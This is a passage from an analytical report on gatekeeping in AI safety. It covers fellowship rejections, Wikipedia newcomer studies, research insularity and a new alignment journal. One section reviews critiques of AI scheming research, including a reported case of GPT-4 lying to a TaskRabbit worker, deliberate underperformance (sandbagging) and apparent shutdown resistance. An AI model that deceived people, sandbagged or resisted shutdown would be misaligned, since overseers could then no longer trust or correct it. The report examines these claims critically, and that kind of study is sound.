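Fellowship applicants adapt as well. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), an analysis of rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, says that applicants reshape each application to look suited to the programme. In their letters, the organisations often advise applicants to publish something. Published work gives the next selector real evidence, but the advice also encourages people to write before they have much to contribute, and LessWrong's moderators then have to review some of what they write.

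### What happened to Wikipedia's newcomers

On Wikipedia, newcomers can publish at once, and other editors can undo, or "revert", their changes. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) investigated whether reverts were driving away people the site would have wanted to keep. They sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Raters who couldn't see the dates used each newcomer's first edits to classify them as a vandal, someone acting in bad faith, someone trying but not succeeding, or a valuable contributor. The researchers considered the last two groups desirable, and counted newcomers as having stayed if they edited again between two and six months after their first session.

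Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of desirable newcomers with a reverted edit in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share of desirable newcomers who stayed fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. The proportion of all newcomers who were desirable held fairly steady during that year, after dropping from 92.2% to 79.8% the year before.

Desirable newcomers who had been reverted had 39% lower odds of staying, after the researchers controlled for the year, the number of edits and several other factors. Reverts made with automated or semi-automated tools were associated with a much larger drop, though that estimate is very uncertain. Users of Huggle, a tool for reverting edits quickly, replied to only 7% of newcomers who tried to discuss a revert, while editors who reverted by hand replied to 56% in 2010.

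This was an observational study, so reverted newcomers may have been less suited to Wikipedia in ways the raters missed. Reverts alone also can't explain most of the decline. Even if no reverted newcomer had ever stayed and everyone else had stayed at a constant rate, the rise in reverts would have reduced the share who stayed from 25.6% to only about 22%, far above the actual 11.7%. Deleted articles, a colder atmosphere and changes unrelated to gatekeeping may account for some of the rest. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill later reproduced some of the findings on hundreds of other wikis.

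Halfaker and colleagues also found signs of people adapting. Editors accepted 12% of proposals for new Wikipedia policies in 2005 and 7% in 2006. Meanwhile, more people wrote "essays", which give non-binding advice, and 22% of the new essays in 2006 began as failed policy proposals.

A later experiment tested whether a welcome could help. The Teahouse is a forum where experienced Wikipedia editors answer beginners' questions. In late 2014 and early 2015, its organisers randomly chose 11,674 new editors to invite and 3,092 to leave out, according to Meta-Wiki's *Teahouse long term new editor retention* (2015). All had made at least five edits soon after registering and had received no serious warnings. Because the invitations were random, differences in motivation can't explain the results.

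In *Evaluating the Impact of the Wikipedia Teahouse on newcomer socialization and retention*, Morgan and Halfaker (2018) found that new editors invited to the Teahouse were over 10% more likely to make at least one edit three to four weeks after registering, and to make at least five edits between two and six months after. These are relative increases, so a rate of 20% would rise to a little over 22%. Both results were only just statistically significant (p = 0.048 and 0.031). Three other combinations of period and activity level also showed increases, but these were not significant. Morgan and Halfaker concluded that invitations helped both occasional and very active newcomers to stay.

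Kindness to newcomers doesn't always keep them contributing. Newcomers loved a tutorial in the form of a game, but it had no effect on how much they contributed afterwards in a randomised test, according to Community Data Science Collective's *Adventures in onboarding new users on Wikipedia*. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) reviews other attempts. In a randomised experiment on German Wikipedia, 42% of newcomers who were given a symbolic award were still active a month later, compared with 35% of the others. A special homepage, tested with 244,060 newcomers in 27 language communities, got slightly more people to make a first edit but didn't make them more likely to stay.

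These results may not carry over to AI safety. A Wikipedia edit can take a minute, and many people who make one don't plan to return, while a fellowship applicant may have spent months preparing and be hoping for a career. Applicants may therefore be harder to discourage, or a rejection may hurt them more. The Teahouse experiment also tested an invitation among newcomers who were mostly in good standing, so it provides little evidence about how help would affect someone a moderator has already rejected.

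### Why alumni figures don't settle the matter

The share of fellowship alumni who work in the field looks like stronger evidence. MATS says about 80% of its former fellows work directly in AI safety or security. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* collected similar claims, including 90% for LASR Labs and 70% (58 of 83) for the Talos Fellowship.

Some of these percentages may not even describe the whole group accurately. In the 2024 survey by MATS, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research, with 49% in jobs or internships and 29% working independently. But only 72 people replied, or 46% of those eligible. The share of everyone eligible who was doing alignment research could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were, to about 90%, if all of them were. MATS describes a later survey, with 123 replies, as biased towards engaged and successful alumni.

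Even a perfect count wouldn't show how much difference MATS made, because it picks people who are already able and keen, and many of them would have entered the field without it. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks this may be the most significant finding, because people that motivated are the most likely to have become alignment researchers anyway.

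An experiment with Wikipedia's MoodBar, a button for sending feedback, shows how large such a bias can be. *MoodBar* (2014) reports that newcomers who used the button and got a useful answer had a retention rate 707% higher than newcomers who sent nothing. But some people who sent feedback and got no help also stayed at higher rates, which must have come from their own skill or motivation. Among everyone with access to the button, the effect on retention was small, partly because few people used it.

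Programmes can ask alumni what would have happened otherwise. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines two different degrees of confidence, and people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp commissioned, used career histories to try to estimate which participants would have succeeded anyway. It estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. This is lower than MATS's 80%, probably in part because the camp has a lower bar and in part because the assessment addressed a harder question.

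Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main goal is to get talented people into the field as fast as possible, and that it doesn't need to be the only reason they get hired. This is a reasonable goal, and an evaluation should therefore measure how much sooner people enter the field. Saving a strong researcher a year is an achievement even if they would have arrived eventually, but the share of alumni working in the field doesn't show how much time MATS saved them.

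Another complication is that somebody equally good might otherwise have got the job. Alumni credit MATS with better skills, a stronger CV and useful contacts. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only move its owner ahead of another applicant.

### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the last people admitted with those who only just missed out, which would be a better test. Because selection is noisy, the two groups should be almost equally capable and motivated. If more of the admitted group later work in the field, the decision probably caused the difference. This method, called regression discontinuity, estimates the effect of being admitted rather than rejected on borderline applicants.

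Suppose a programme scores 1,000 applicants and admits everyone with 80 or more. Eighteen months later, it checks which applicants are working full time on AI safety.

| Score | Applicants | Decision | Working in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 700 | Rejected | 20% |
| 70–74 | 100 | Rejected | 50% |
| 75–79 | 100 | Rejected | 55% |
| 80–84 | 50 | Admitted | 70% |
| 85–89 | 50 | Admitted | 75% |

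Overall, 72.5% of those admitted work in the field, compared with about 27% of those rejected, a gap of 45 points. Between the two groups next to the cut-off, the gap is 15 points, which still slightly overstates the effect of admission because the admitted group had better scores. On both sides of the cut-off, the share working in the field rises by about one percentage point for each point of score. Extending the two trends to a score of exactly 80 gives 67.5% with admission and 57.5% without, so the admission decision accounts for 10 points.

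Pupils at selective schools are much more likely to go to university and later earn more, but economists comparing pupils just above and just below the entrance threshold have typically found no detectable effect on test scores in the short run. For research careers, Thomas-Walters points to a study of early-career grants by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018). Applicants just above the funding threshold won more than twice as much funding over the next eight years as those just below it, partly because those who missed out applied for later grants less often. This is better evidence than any personal account that rejection can make capable people stop trying, though the applicants were scientists with doctorates, not newcomers to a field.

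The method needs a large sample. Even a simple comparison needs about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 70%. A single round of MATS is too small, so MATS would have to combine several rounds or pool its data with other programmes.

MATS would also have to choose the right cut-off. It used a central score to decide which applicants reached the mentors, but it says mentors almost never ranked anyone from the lowest-scoring tenths of that group. Applicants just above and just below that cut-off therefore had nearly the same, near-zero chance of a place. Comparing people who got offers with people on the waiting list would be more informative, although mentors may have had good, unrecorded reasons for their rankings.

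ARENA, which teaches machine-learning skills to people entering AI safety, has already studied applicants near its admissions cut-off but hasn't published the results. Someone involved in running it said attending did have an effect, but that it might come from having ARENA on one's CV. A cut-off comparison can't separate the benefit of the training from the benefit of the credential, or show whether the people admitted gained or the people rejected lost. If an employer prefers someone who attended to an equally good applicant who just missed out, the gap between them grows while the field stays the same size.

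Someone who has worked with ML4Good, which runs introductory training camps, raised a different objection. They argued that a camp of 15 people exists mainly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that a comparison at the cut-off leaves those three out. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference to those near the cut-off. Neither has data on this. The comparison would still help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places, even if it couldn't show whether the programme should exist.

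### When rejection points people somewhere better

Some people who leave after a rejection end up in work that suits them better. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* divides rejected applicants into those who narrowly missed out, those who need more training, those who applied to the wrong kind of programme, and those who are unlikely to fit anywhere in the field. A lawyer rejected from a technical fellowship may do more good in governance. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors, grantmakers and people who can run organisations. If that is right, steering some applicants away from junior research would help both them and the field.

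For a rejection to help applicants find something that suits them better, the programme has to know what that would be and tell them. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, and invites overqualified applicants to apply as teachers. Horizon, which runs a programme for careers in policy, offers its best rejected applicants an expenses-paid workshop in Washington. But many organisations send every rejected applicant the same letter. Nearly all the letters suggest reapplying, and almost half recommend BlueDot's introductory courses, which are little use to applicants who have already taken them.

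Detailed feedback takes time, and in some countries it creates legal risks if it suggests that an employer discriminated. A general rejection letter can still be kind. A model letter for a fellowship in Lisbon, in *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons*, tells applicants that the decision is not a judgement of their potential and that they can start on most of the course material on their own.

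Nobody seems to have tested whether better rejection letters keep more people in the field or direct them to more suitable work. A programme could test this cheaply by writing two versions, sending each to a random half of the people it rejects, and counting how many reapply or take up related work. The test wouldn't change who is admitted. MATS turned down enough people in summer 2026 to send each version to about 1,000 of them. A test of that size would very probably detect a rise in the reapplication rate from 20% to 26%.

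## Insularity and what gets researched

Filtering also affects the researchers who get in. If they mostly cite, fund, hire and review one another, they may keep returning to questions they already find interesting and miss what outsiders know. Critics of AI safety, including some who work in the field, say this has happened.

### What counts as insularity

Insularity means measurable closure, such as the share of a group's citations, grants, jobs or reviews that go to its own members. That share means little unless it is compared with the group's share of the people working on the same problem. A group that gives 80% of its citations to its own members is neglecting most of the relevant work if it makes up 10% of those people, but if it makes up 80%, it is citing its own members about as often as one would expect.

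Specialisation can look like insularity. Heart surgeons mostly cite other heart surgeons because they study the same organ. They would be insular only if they ignored good work on the heart by people outside their circle.

Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they reached their views independently, rather than by trusting the same few colleagues. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) tried to get independent views by asking the experts interviewed not to defer to other people's opinions.

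*From Paperclips to Bombs* cites survey figures showing that 56.5% of LessWrong users worked in computing, 67.1% were atheists and 63.9% favoured consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. People this similar may share blind spots, but they aren't necessarily insular, because they could still read and hire from outside the group.

The answer also depends on how one defines the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition on which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. They argue that this definition conflicts with how people in the field talk about it. The simple definition would include a study of racial bias in hiring software, so a specialist in rogue AI who ignores that study would be neglecting part of their own field, rather than only specialising, as they would be under a narrower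 definition that excludes it.

### Forums, forecasts and prizes as one community

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues made the best-known academic case that AI safety is a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own methods for deciding what is true. They studied forecasting, research papers, prize competitions, and online community-building through forums and career advice.

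They argue that these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group because of an interest in ethics, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads safety research from the forums in the evenings. At each stage, the same community informs and encourages the student. Its members also work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. According to an abstract published by CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, this gives them continued influence over the global debate about AI.

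The study is an ethnography, so it describes how a community works but doesn't measure how closed it is. Most sciences have career advice, conferences and prizes, and the study doesn't compare AI safety with another young field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) interprets the study as evidence that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, which risks everyone thinking alike. To counter this, the paper proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly, so that outsiders can check the claims of even a tight-knit group.

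In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast interview by Hendrix (2024), Ahmed also said that some computer science professors took money from the FTX Future Fund to get a semester off from teaching. According to Ahmed, they saw it as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it. That the community's money reached outsiders is evidence against the community being completely closed, but it also shows how a funder can influence what outsiders study without persuading them of anything.

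The critics' own publishing arrangements were also fairly closed. Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Jenna Burrell, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix that the contributors peer-reviewed each other's papers. The editors said that several papers had struggled to get published because earlier reviewers thought them too negative about the community. If so, the critics created their own venue for much the same reason the alignment researchers had.

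### Who writes papers with whom

The most detailed figures come from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They compared AI safety with AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers mainly about something else, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

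Each paper got a score equal to its safety keywords divided by all its safety and ethics keywords, and authors got scores from their papers. Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking people who had written together. They measured segregation as homophily, the share of links that join people on the same side:

homophily = same-side links / (same-side links + cross-side links)

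The result was 83.1%, compared with about 50% if the sides were equally large and people chose collaborators at random. Roytburg and Miller also compared the result with those from networks with shuffled labels or rewired links, and found that chance was very unlikely to explain it.

However, some of this homophily is automatic, because authors get their labels from their papers and co-authors share at least one paper. Suppose everyone writes two papers, a coin toss decides whether each is about safety or ethics, and people choose co-authors without regard to subject. Anyone with one paper of each kind gets a random label. Two people who have written a safety paper together each have a 3/4 chance of a safety label, so their labels match with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%. Shuffling the labels would give 50%, so the test could show segregation even if nobody preferred co-authors from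 their own field.

The observed 83.1% is still well above 62.5%, and the two groups probably do work apart. But 51% of the authors in the network had keywords from both sides, so the groups are less distinct than they appear from the headline figure. When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author, only 46.5% of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers.

They also removed the authors with the most connections, to find out how far collaboration between the sides depended on them:

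| Authors removed | Same-side links | Cross-side links |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 16.9% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 14.2% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 10.3% |
| 300 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 400 | 90.7% | 9.3% |

Removing 200 well-connected authors, about 4% of the network, reduced the share of collaborations between safety and ethics researchers by about two-fifths. This group therefore accounts for a disproportionate amount of the collaboration between the two fields.

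Roytburg and Miller go further and call the connection between the fields extremely fragile. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that 58.0% of these chains passed through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people. But with the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics, and arises because a few prolific people connect almost everyone in the network.

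The removal test doesn't show unusual fragility either. Removing 200 authors reduced the share of chains that ran through the top 5% by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 in the rewired networks. These figures show the real network deteriorating less than the comparison networks, although Roytburg and Miller write that it deteriorates much faster.

Their last measure is how many pairs of authors are connected by a short chain of co-authorship. A co-author is one step away, and a co-author's co-author is two.

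| Maximum steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The gap is real but modest. At five and seven steps, an ethics researcher is more likely to be connected to a random safety researcher than to another random ethics researcher.

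The study also provides little evidence about the community around LessWrong. Its safety keywords include jailbreaking, explainability and robustness, which many people study without visiting the forums. It leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the alignment work appears. So it shows a gap between two sets of topics at academic conferences, and specialisation could explain much of it. A better test of insularity would be to count how often each group cites the other's work on a question both study, such as how to make a model's decisions understandable. Roytburg and Miller have released their code and filtered data with the 2026 version of the paper, and such a study could start from those.

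### Research with human subjects

If closed filters narrow the agenda, some useful kinds of research should be rare even though researchers value them. One candidate is research that collects data directly from people through experiments, interviews or fieldwork. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveying 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewing 17 of them. Of the 93, 32 were technical researchers, 26 studied AI in its social setting ("sociotechnical" research), 25 worked in governance and 10 worked in philosophy and related subjects.

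Researchers in every discipline wanted to do more of this work than they did. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical and governance researchers, and they had a weaker preference for human studies over alternatives such as automated benchmarks.

Both technical and sociotechnical researchers preferred human studies for serious, current risks. Sociotechnical researchers rated them 0.74 points more useful than the alternatives, and technical researchers about 0.42 points. For future risks, the preference was 0.33 points weaker among all respondents. The model therefore predicts that technical researchers see almost no difference (0.09 points) for a serious future risk, such as human extinction. Their weaker preference might reflect bias against unfamiliar methods, but it is also harder to run an experiment on people about a system that nobody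 has built.

Bo and colleagues asked what had held people back, and respondents rated practical problems highest. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time scored 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, compared with 1.0 for harm to their chances of publication and 0.93 for harm to their careers. One interviewee had dropped a $300,000 study after losing a grant, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Even without any gatekeeping, a field would still produce more of the cheaper research.

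The interviews provide more direct evidence of gatekeeping. Several junior researchers said that supervisors or institutions had discouraged work with human subjects or didn't see its value. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions they cared about while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. But the student's supervisor was a conventional computer scientist who wanted better benchmark scores, and 71% of the survey respondents worked in academia. These accounts are at least as much evidence that universities narrow the agenda as that AI safety organisations do.

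Bo and colleagues also argue that AI safety fellowships train people well but reflect the field's narrow choice of methods. This is plausible, since mentors choose most fellows, but the paper includes no count of what fellows work on. The researchers recruited participants mainly through one conference, people in industry were underrepresented, and those who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in human studies. The researchers had all done human studies themselves, which helped them ask good questions but may have made them more likely to see a lack of such studies as a fault.

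### Shared funders and close friends

The broader argument that closed filters narrow the research agenda starts with funding. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that Coefficient Giving, one of the handful of funders behind the fellowships, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. It therefore has a reason to go easy on Coefficient Giving, so its criticisms aren't obviously self-serving, but it is not an independent observer.

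The $205 million figure is reliable, but it shows only that one funder is large. Determining whether funding is concentrated would require the total from all sources, including AI companies and governments.

The research agenda depends on how independently funders judge proposals. Suppose an unusual project has a 20% chance of appealing to any one funder. If it can apply to five funders who decide independently, its chance of getting at least one grant is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five follow the same adviser, its chance is still 20%. A field with many donors can therefore support as narrow a range of research as a field with one. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI safety funders agree independently and how often they follow one another.

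The funders' defence is that they paid for this work when hardly anyone else would. Transformer says that American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, and credits effective altruists with making AI risk a priority very early. This explains how a few people came to have so much influence over what gets funded without anyone planning to exclude outsiders, but it doesn't show that they should keep it. Newer funders may not broaden the agenda much, though. Bo and colleagues point out that grant programmes from OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute also focused on technical alignment.

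Social ties could make funders and researchers think alike without formal coordination. Transformer says it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or partners in their own office or at a leading AI company. Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center started the testing organisation METR, was by then head of safety at a US government AI centre and married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. These specific connections can be checked, but the claim about Bay Area researchers in general is a journalist's impression. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts of interest in good faith.

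Academics also marry one another and review their friends' papers, so the ties aren't unusual. The defence of hiring through them is that it saves time. Alex Altair, who runs a small research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take on somebody he knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. This is a good reason for a small team with no recruitment staff. But the MATS figures on references showed that connections help people get selected, and there is much less evidence that connections predict better work.

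### Rediscovering known methods

Interpretability is a more concrete test, because insiders and outsiders were studying the same kind of system. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two communities. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, were analysing the insides of language models by 2016 and had their own workshop by 2018. Mechanistic interpretability, which aims to work out the algorithms a network has learned, began with image models. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term in 2020. Its researchers moved on to language models in 2021, without engaging much with the NLP researchers already studying them.

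According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic interpretability researchers reinvented some of the older NLP community's methods and repeated its arguments. One example is probing, in which a researcher trains a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to see whether it contains some piece of information, such as whether a word is a noun. The classifier can succeed even if the model doesn't use that information. NLP researchers had also found that, in badly designed experiments, probes could appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines and with experiments that changed the internal activity to see whether the output changed too. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that later mechanistic work with probes, and with a newer tool called the sparse autoencoder, drew many of the same criticisms.

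They also observe that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability start their reading lists on language models with work from 2021 or 2022. Newcomers who rely on those guides could easily miss earlier work. This is close to the definition of insularity, since the neglected work was on the same problem and anybody could read it.

Some of this neglect of NLP was common across machine learning, however. Saphra found that papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, cited the main computer vision conference more than three times as often as all the main NLP conferences combined. AI safety researchers may have picked up the habit from the wider field.

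Defenders also argue that the newer work's detailed accounts of mechanisms give deeper insight than the older methods, a view reported in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Saphra and Wiegreffe partly agree. They credit the mechanistic researchers with explaining how pairs of components called attention heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, which went beyond earlier studies of single heads. Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the NLP side, and they support their case with parallels between papers rather than a count of citations. The parallels are specific enough to show some rediscovery, but they don't show how much effort it wasted.

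The two communities have since moved closer together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review for AI safety researchers, introduces probes and other NLP methods and says they can sometimes replace mechanistic analysis. Money and students helped bring NLP researchers in. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza," Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in a passage that Transformer quotes. The same incentives could draw too many people into one approach. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. But Google DeepMind had just scaled back some of its mechanistic work when the article appeared, so at least one major group was willing to change course.

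### Scheming models and signing apes

Insularity could also affect how researchers interpret their results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Its 12 authors were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

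Ape-language researchers reported successes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water" and "bird". Herbert Terrace, a Columbia University psychologist who had hoped for similar results, recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. His longest "sentence", 16 signs asking for an orange, had no grammatical structure. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

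Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated language. In a famous example, GPT-4 supposedly tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to him about being a machine. But according to Summerfield and colleagues, a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and done the browsing. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The result shows that models can hide what they know, but instruction-following would explain it as well as scheming would.

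If a model is told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, and it wavers between the two, readers may see a machine fighting for survival. One suggested control is to give the model an equally contradictory instruction about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the conflict between instructions explains the behaviour, and there is no need to assume a wish to survive.

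They connect these problems to insularity, saying that a small set of overlapping authors from a "tight-knit community" wrote most of the papers and that people worried about dangerous AI may be inclined to find it. They don't report how many authors overlap or whether papers by outsiders had better controls. They document flaws in particular experiments, but their explanation for those flaws is a hypothesis.

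The history of ape language research doesn't clearly support that hypothesis either. The work was done at universities, and academic institutions didn't prevent the errors. An insider who had believed in the project exposed them using its complete records, which suggests that access to the raw evidence may matter more than who belongs to the group. Summerfield and colleagues say that researchers who study AI scheming have high standards for releasing data and code, and that more of them are using controls, though the GPT-4 prompts and transcript were never public. Their examples all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and they don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models.

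### Distrust between academics and the forums

AI safety researchers defend building their own institutions mainly by arguing that academia didn't want their field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". If reviewers dismiss a subject, its supporters can't reasonably wait for approval before studying it.

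This argument was stronger ten years ago. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" with plenty of students. The remaining argument is about speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and compared three months at the frontier to three years elsewhere. That justifies publishing before review, but not skipping outside review altogether, especially for claims that governments may act on.

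In a 2023 LessWrong post, Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual venues. Some said they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and others said they were too busy. Another answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Krueger was summarising conversations, so it's unclear how common each answer was. The last is the most telling because it describes researchers choosing to stay within their own circle, which a faster journal wouldn't change.

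Many academics also distrust LessWrong because of its content. Transformer mentions posts on transhumanism and "techno-eugenics", and confident claims about how AI systems will reason. Krueger warned that such claims lead some established researchers to place the site's users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little and are very sure of themselves. The Alignment Forum admits members largely through their work on LessWrong, so sceptical academics who want to join usually have to prove themselves on a site they don't respect. These are reports of what academics think, and a survey could easily check how many agree.

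Companies narrow the agenda for different reasons. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. Another former employee, a researcher, said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its risks. If these anonymous sources are right, company review works against the safety community's concerns, and more openness on the forums would not fix it.

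Defenders of the forums can fairly say that the debate is public, and that a completely closed community would not host attacks on its basic assumptions. Krueger published his criticism on LessWrong. Eric Drexler, who has written about advanced technology for decades, argued on the EA Forum that AI safety studies had put problems in a "dangerously narrow frame" by assuming that any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal with a drive to survive. However, a public post only helps if people with relevant knowledge read it and reply. The NLP researchers had also published openly, but others still ended up rediscovering their methods.

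## Expert review as another filter

Peer review assigns experts to read a paper carefully. An editor sends the finished paper to two or more of them, they report on its faults, and the editor decides whether to publish it. Alignment researchers who wanted this scrutiny mostly had to send their work to venues that served other fields. The Alignment Journal is meant to give them a venue for their own field.

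### Judging people, reactions and papers

The Alignment Forum's administrators judge people when they choose members, and karma records readers' reactions. Expert reviewers judge a single finished work, so its quality should decide the outcome, whether or not the author is famous.

| | Membership | Readers' votes | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to earn, then immediate publication | Hours to days | Weeks to months for each paper |
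| Cost | Administrators' time, once per person | A little of many readers' time | Hours of several experts' time for each paper |
| Depth | No check on later work | Anything from a glance to a detailed comment | At least two full readings, if the reviewers do their job |
| Feedback to the author | Often none | A score and sometimes comments | Written reports |
| Value outside the community | Little | Little | A publication that universities recognise |

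Cost limits how much work experts can review. The Alignment Journal's founders think it reasonable to pay reviewers a total of about $3,000 per paper. The Alignment Forum carried roughly two posts a day in its first three years. Reviewing every post at that price would cost about $2.2 million a year, more than the $1.7 million in donations that LessWrong and Lightcone's smaller projects used in 2025. A cheaper filter therefore has to come first, and work that it wrongly rejects may never reach an expert.

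Reviewers may judge the author as well as the paper. The Alignment Journal requires authors to put each paper on a public preprint server under their own names before submitting it. This gets the work to readers quickly, but it also lets reviewers see whether they have heard of the author.

### What the journal's founders want to fix

In April 2026, the Alignment Journal's founders described the faults they saw in existing venues. Traditional journals are slow and conservative, and often don't know the alignment literature. Machine-learning conferences are faster but favour short-term gains in capability over understanding, and their reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated. Workshops have weak filters and don't provide the formal publications that academic careers depend on. On forums, usually only the most popular work gets deep expert scrutiny.

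These are the founders' opinions, but organisers elsewhere have reported some of the same problems. In October, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) dropped its single yearly deadline, which it had shared with a conference. Its organisers had to assign every reviewer at once, so they chose people by availability and not necessarily by expertise. They also had to announce every decision on the same day, even when a reviewer had failed to deliver or a paper needed more discussion.

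The founders of the Alignment Journal chose rolling submissions for similar reasons. They also planned several less common features.

Each accepted paper comes with a second abstract, written by a reviewer, to help readers decide whether to read it. The founders' instructions for an earlier trial suggested 150 to 500 words and asked reviewers to describe specific weaknesses instead of giving an overall verdict. One reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, gave newcomers far more information than a karma score would. He explained what was new in a paper on decision theory, then warned that its theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for novel mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic".

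The authors don't have to endorse this abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the editors can't agree on the wording. An editor who wants to keep a good paper may therefore press the reviewer to soften a criticism. Reports on rejected papers go privately to the authors, so the public gets no explanation.

Researchers can nominate themselves or others to review any paper that has passed the editors' first check, though editors still assess each nominee's expertise. Open nominations could bring in people the editors have never met, but an author's friends can volunteer too. The founders think that risk is probably smaller than when authors suggest their own reviewers, which many journals allow. Because the list of papers is public, people can also work out that a paper was rejected or withdrawn if it is never published.

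Reviewers stay anonymous while they discuss a paper, and the discussion is confidential. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. The founders concede that a reviewer could still unfairly block a good paper without anyone finding out. A reviewer risks later embarrassment by supporting a bad paper but risks little by blocking a good one, so this arrangement discourages wrong acceptances more than wrong rejections.

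The Alignment Journal had already been inviting selected authors when MacKinlay and colleagues announced on 22 October that submissions were open to everyone. Around that time, its homepage listed four papers under review, which needed nine reviewers between them and had three. The papers may have just been posted, so the shortfall doesn't show that the journal is failing to recruit reviewers. The journal does not appear to have published a paper by early December.

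### What a reviewer would earn

The Alignment Journal's founders expected to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and suggested this formula as a starting point:

payment = (100 + 20 × pages) × quality + 100 × weeks early + abstract bonus

Quality is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise. Weeks early means weeks before a four-week deadline, and the reviewer who writes the public abstract gets $300. For a 20-page paper, the formula gives:

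| | Standard review within three weeks | Excellent review within two weeks, with abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base payment | $500 | $500 |
| Extra for excellence | – | $500 |
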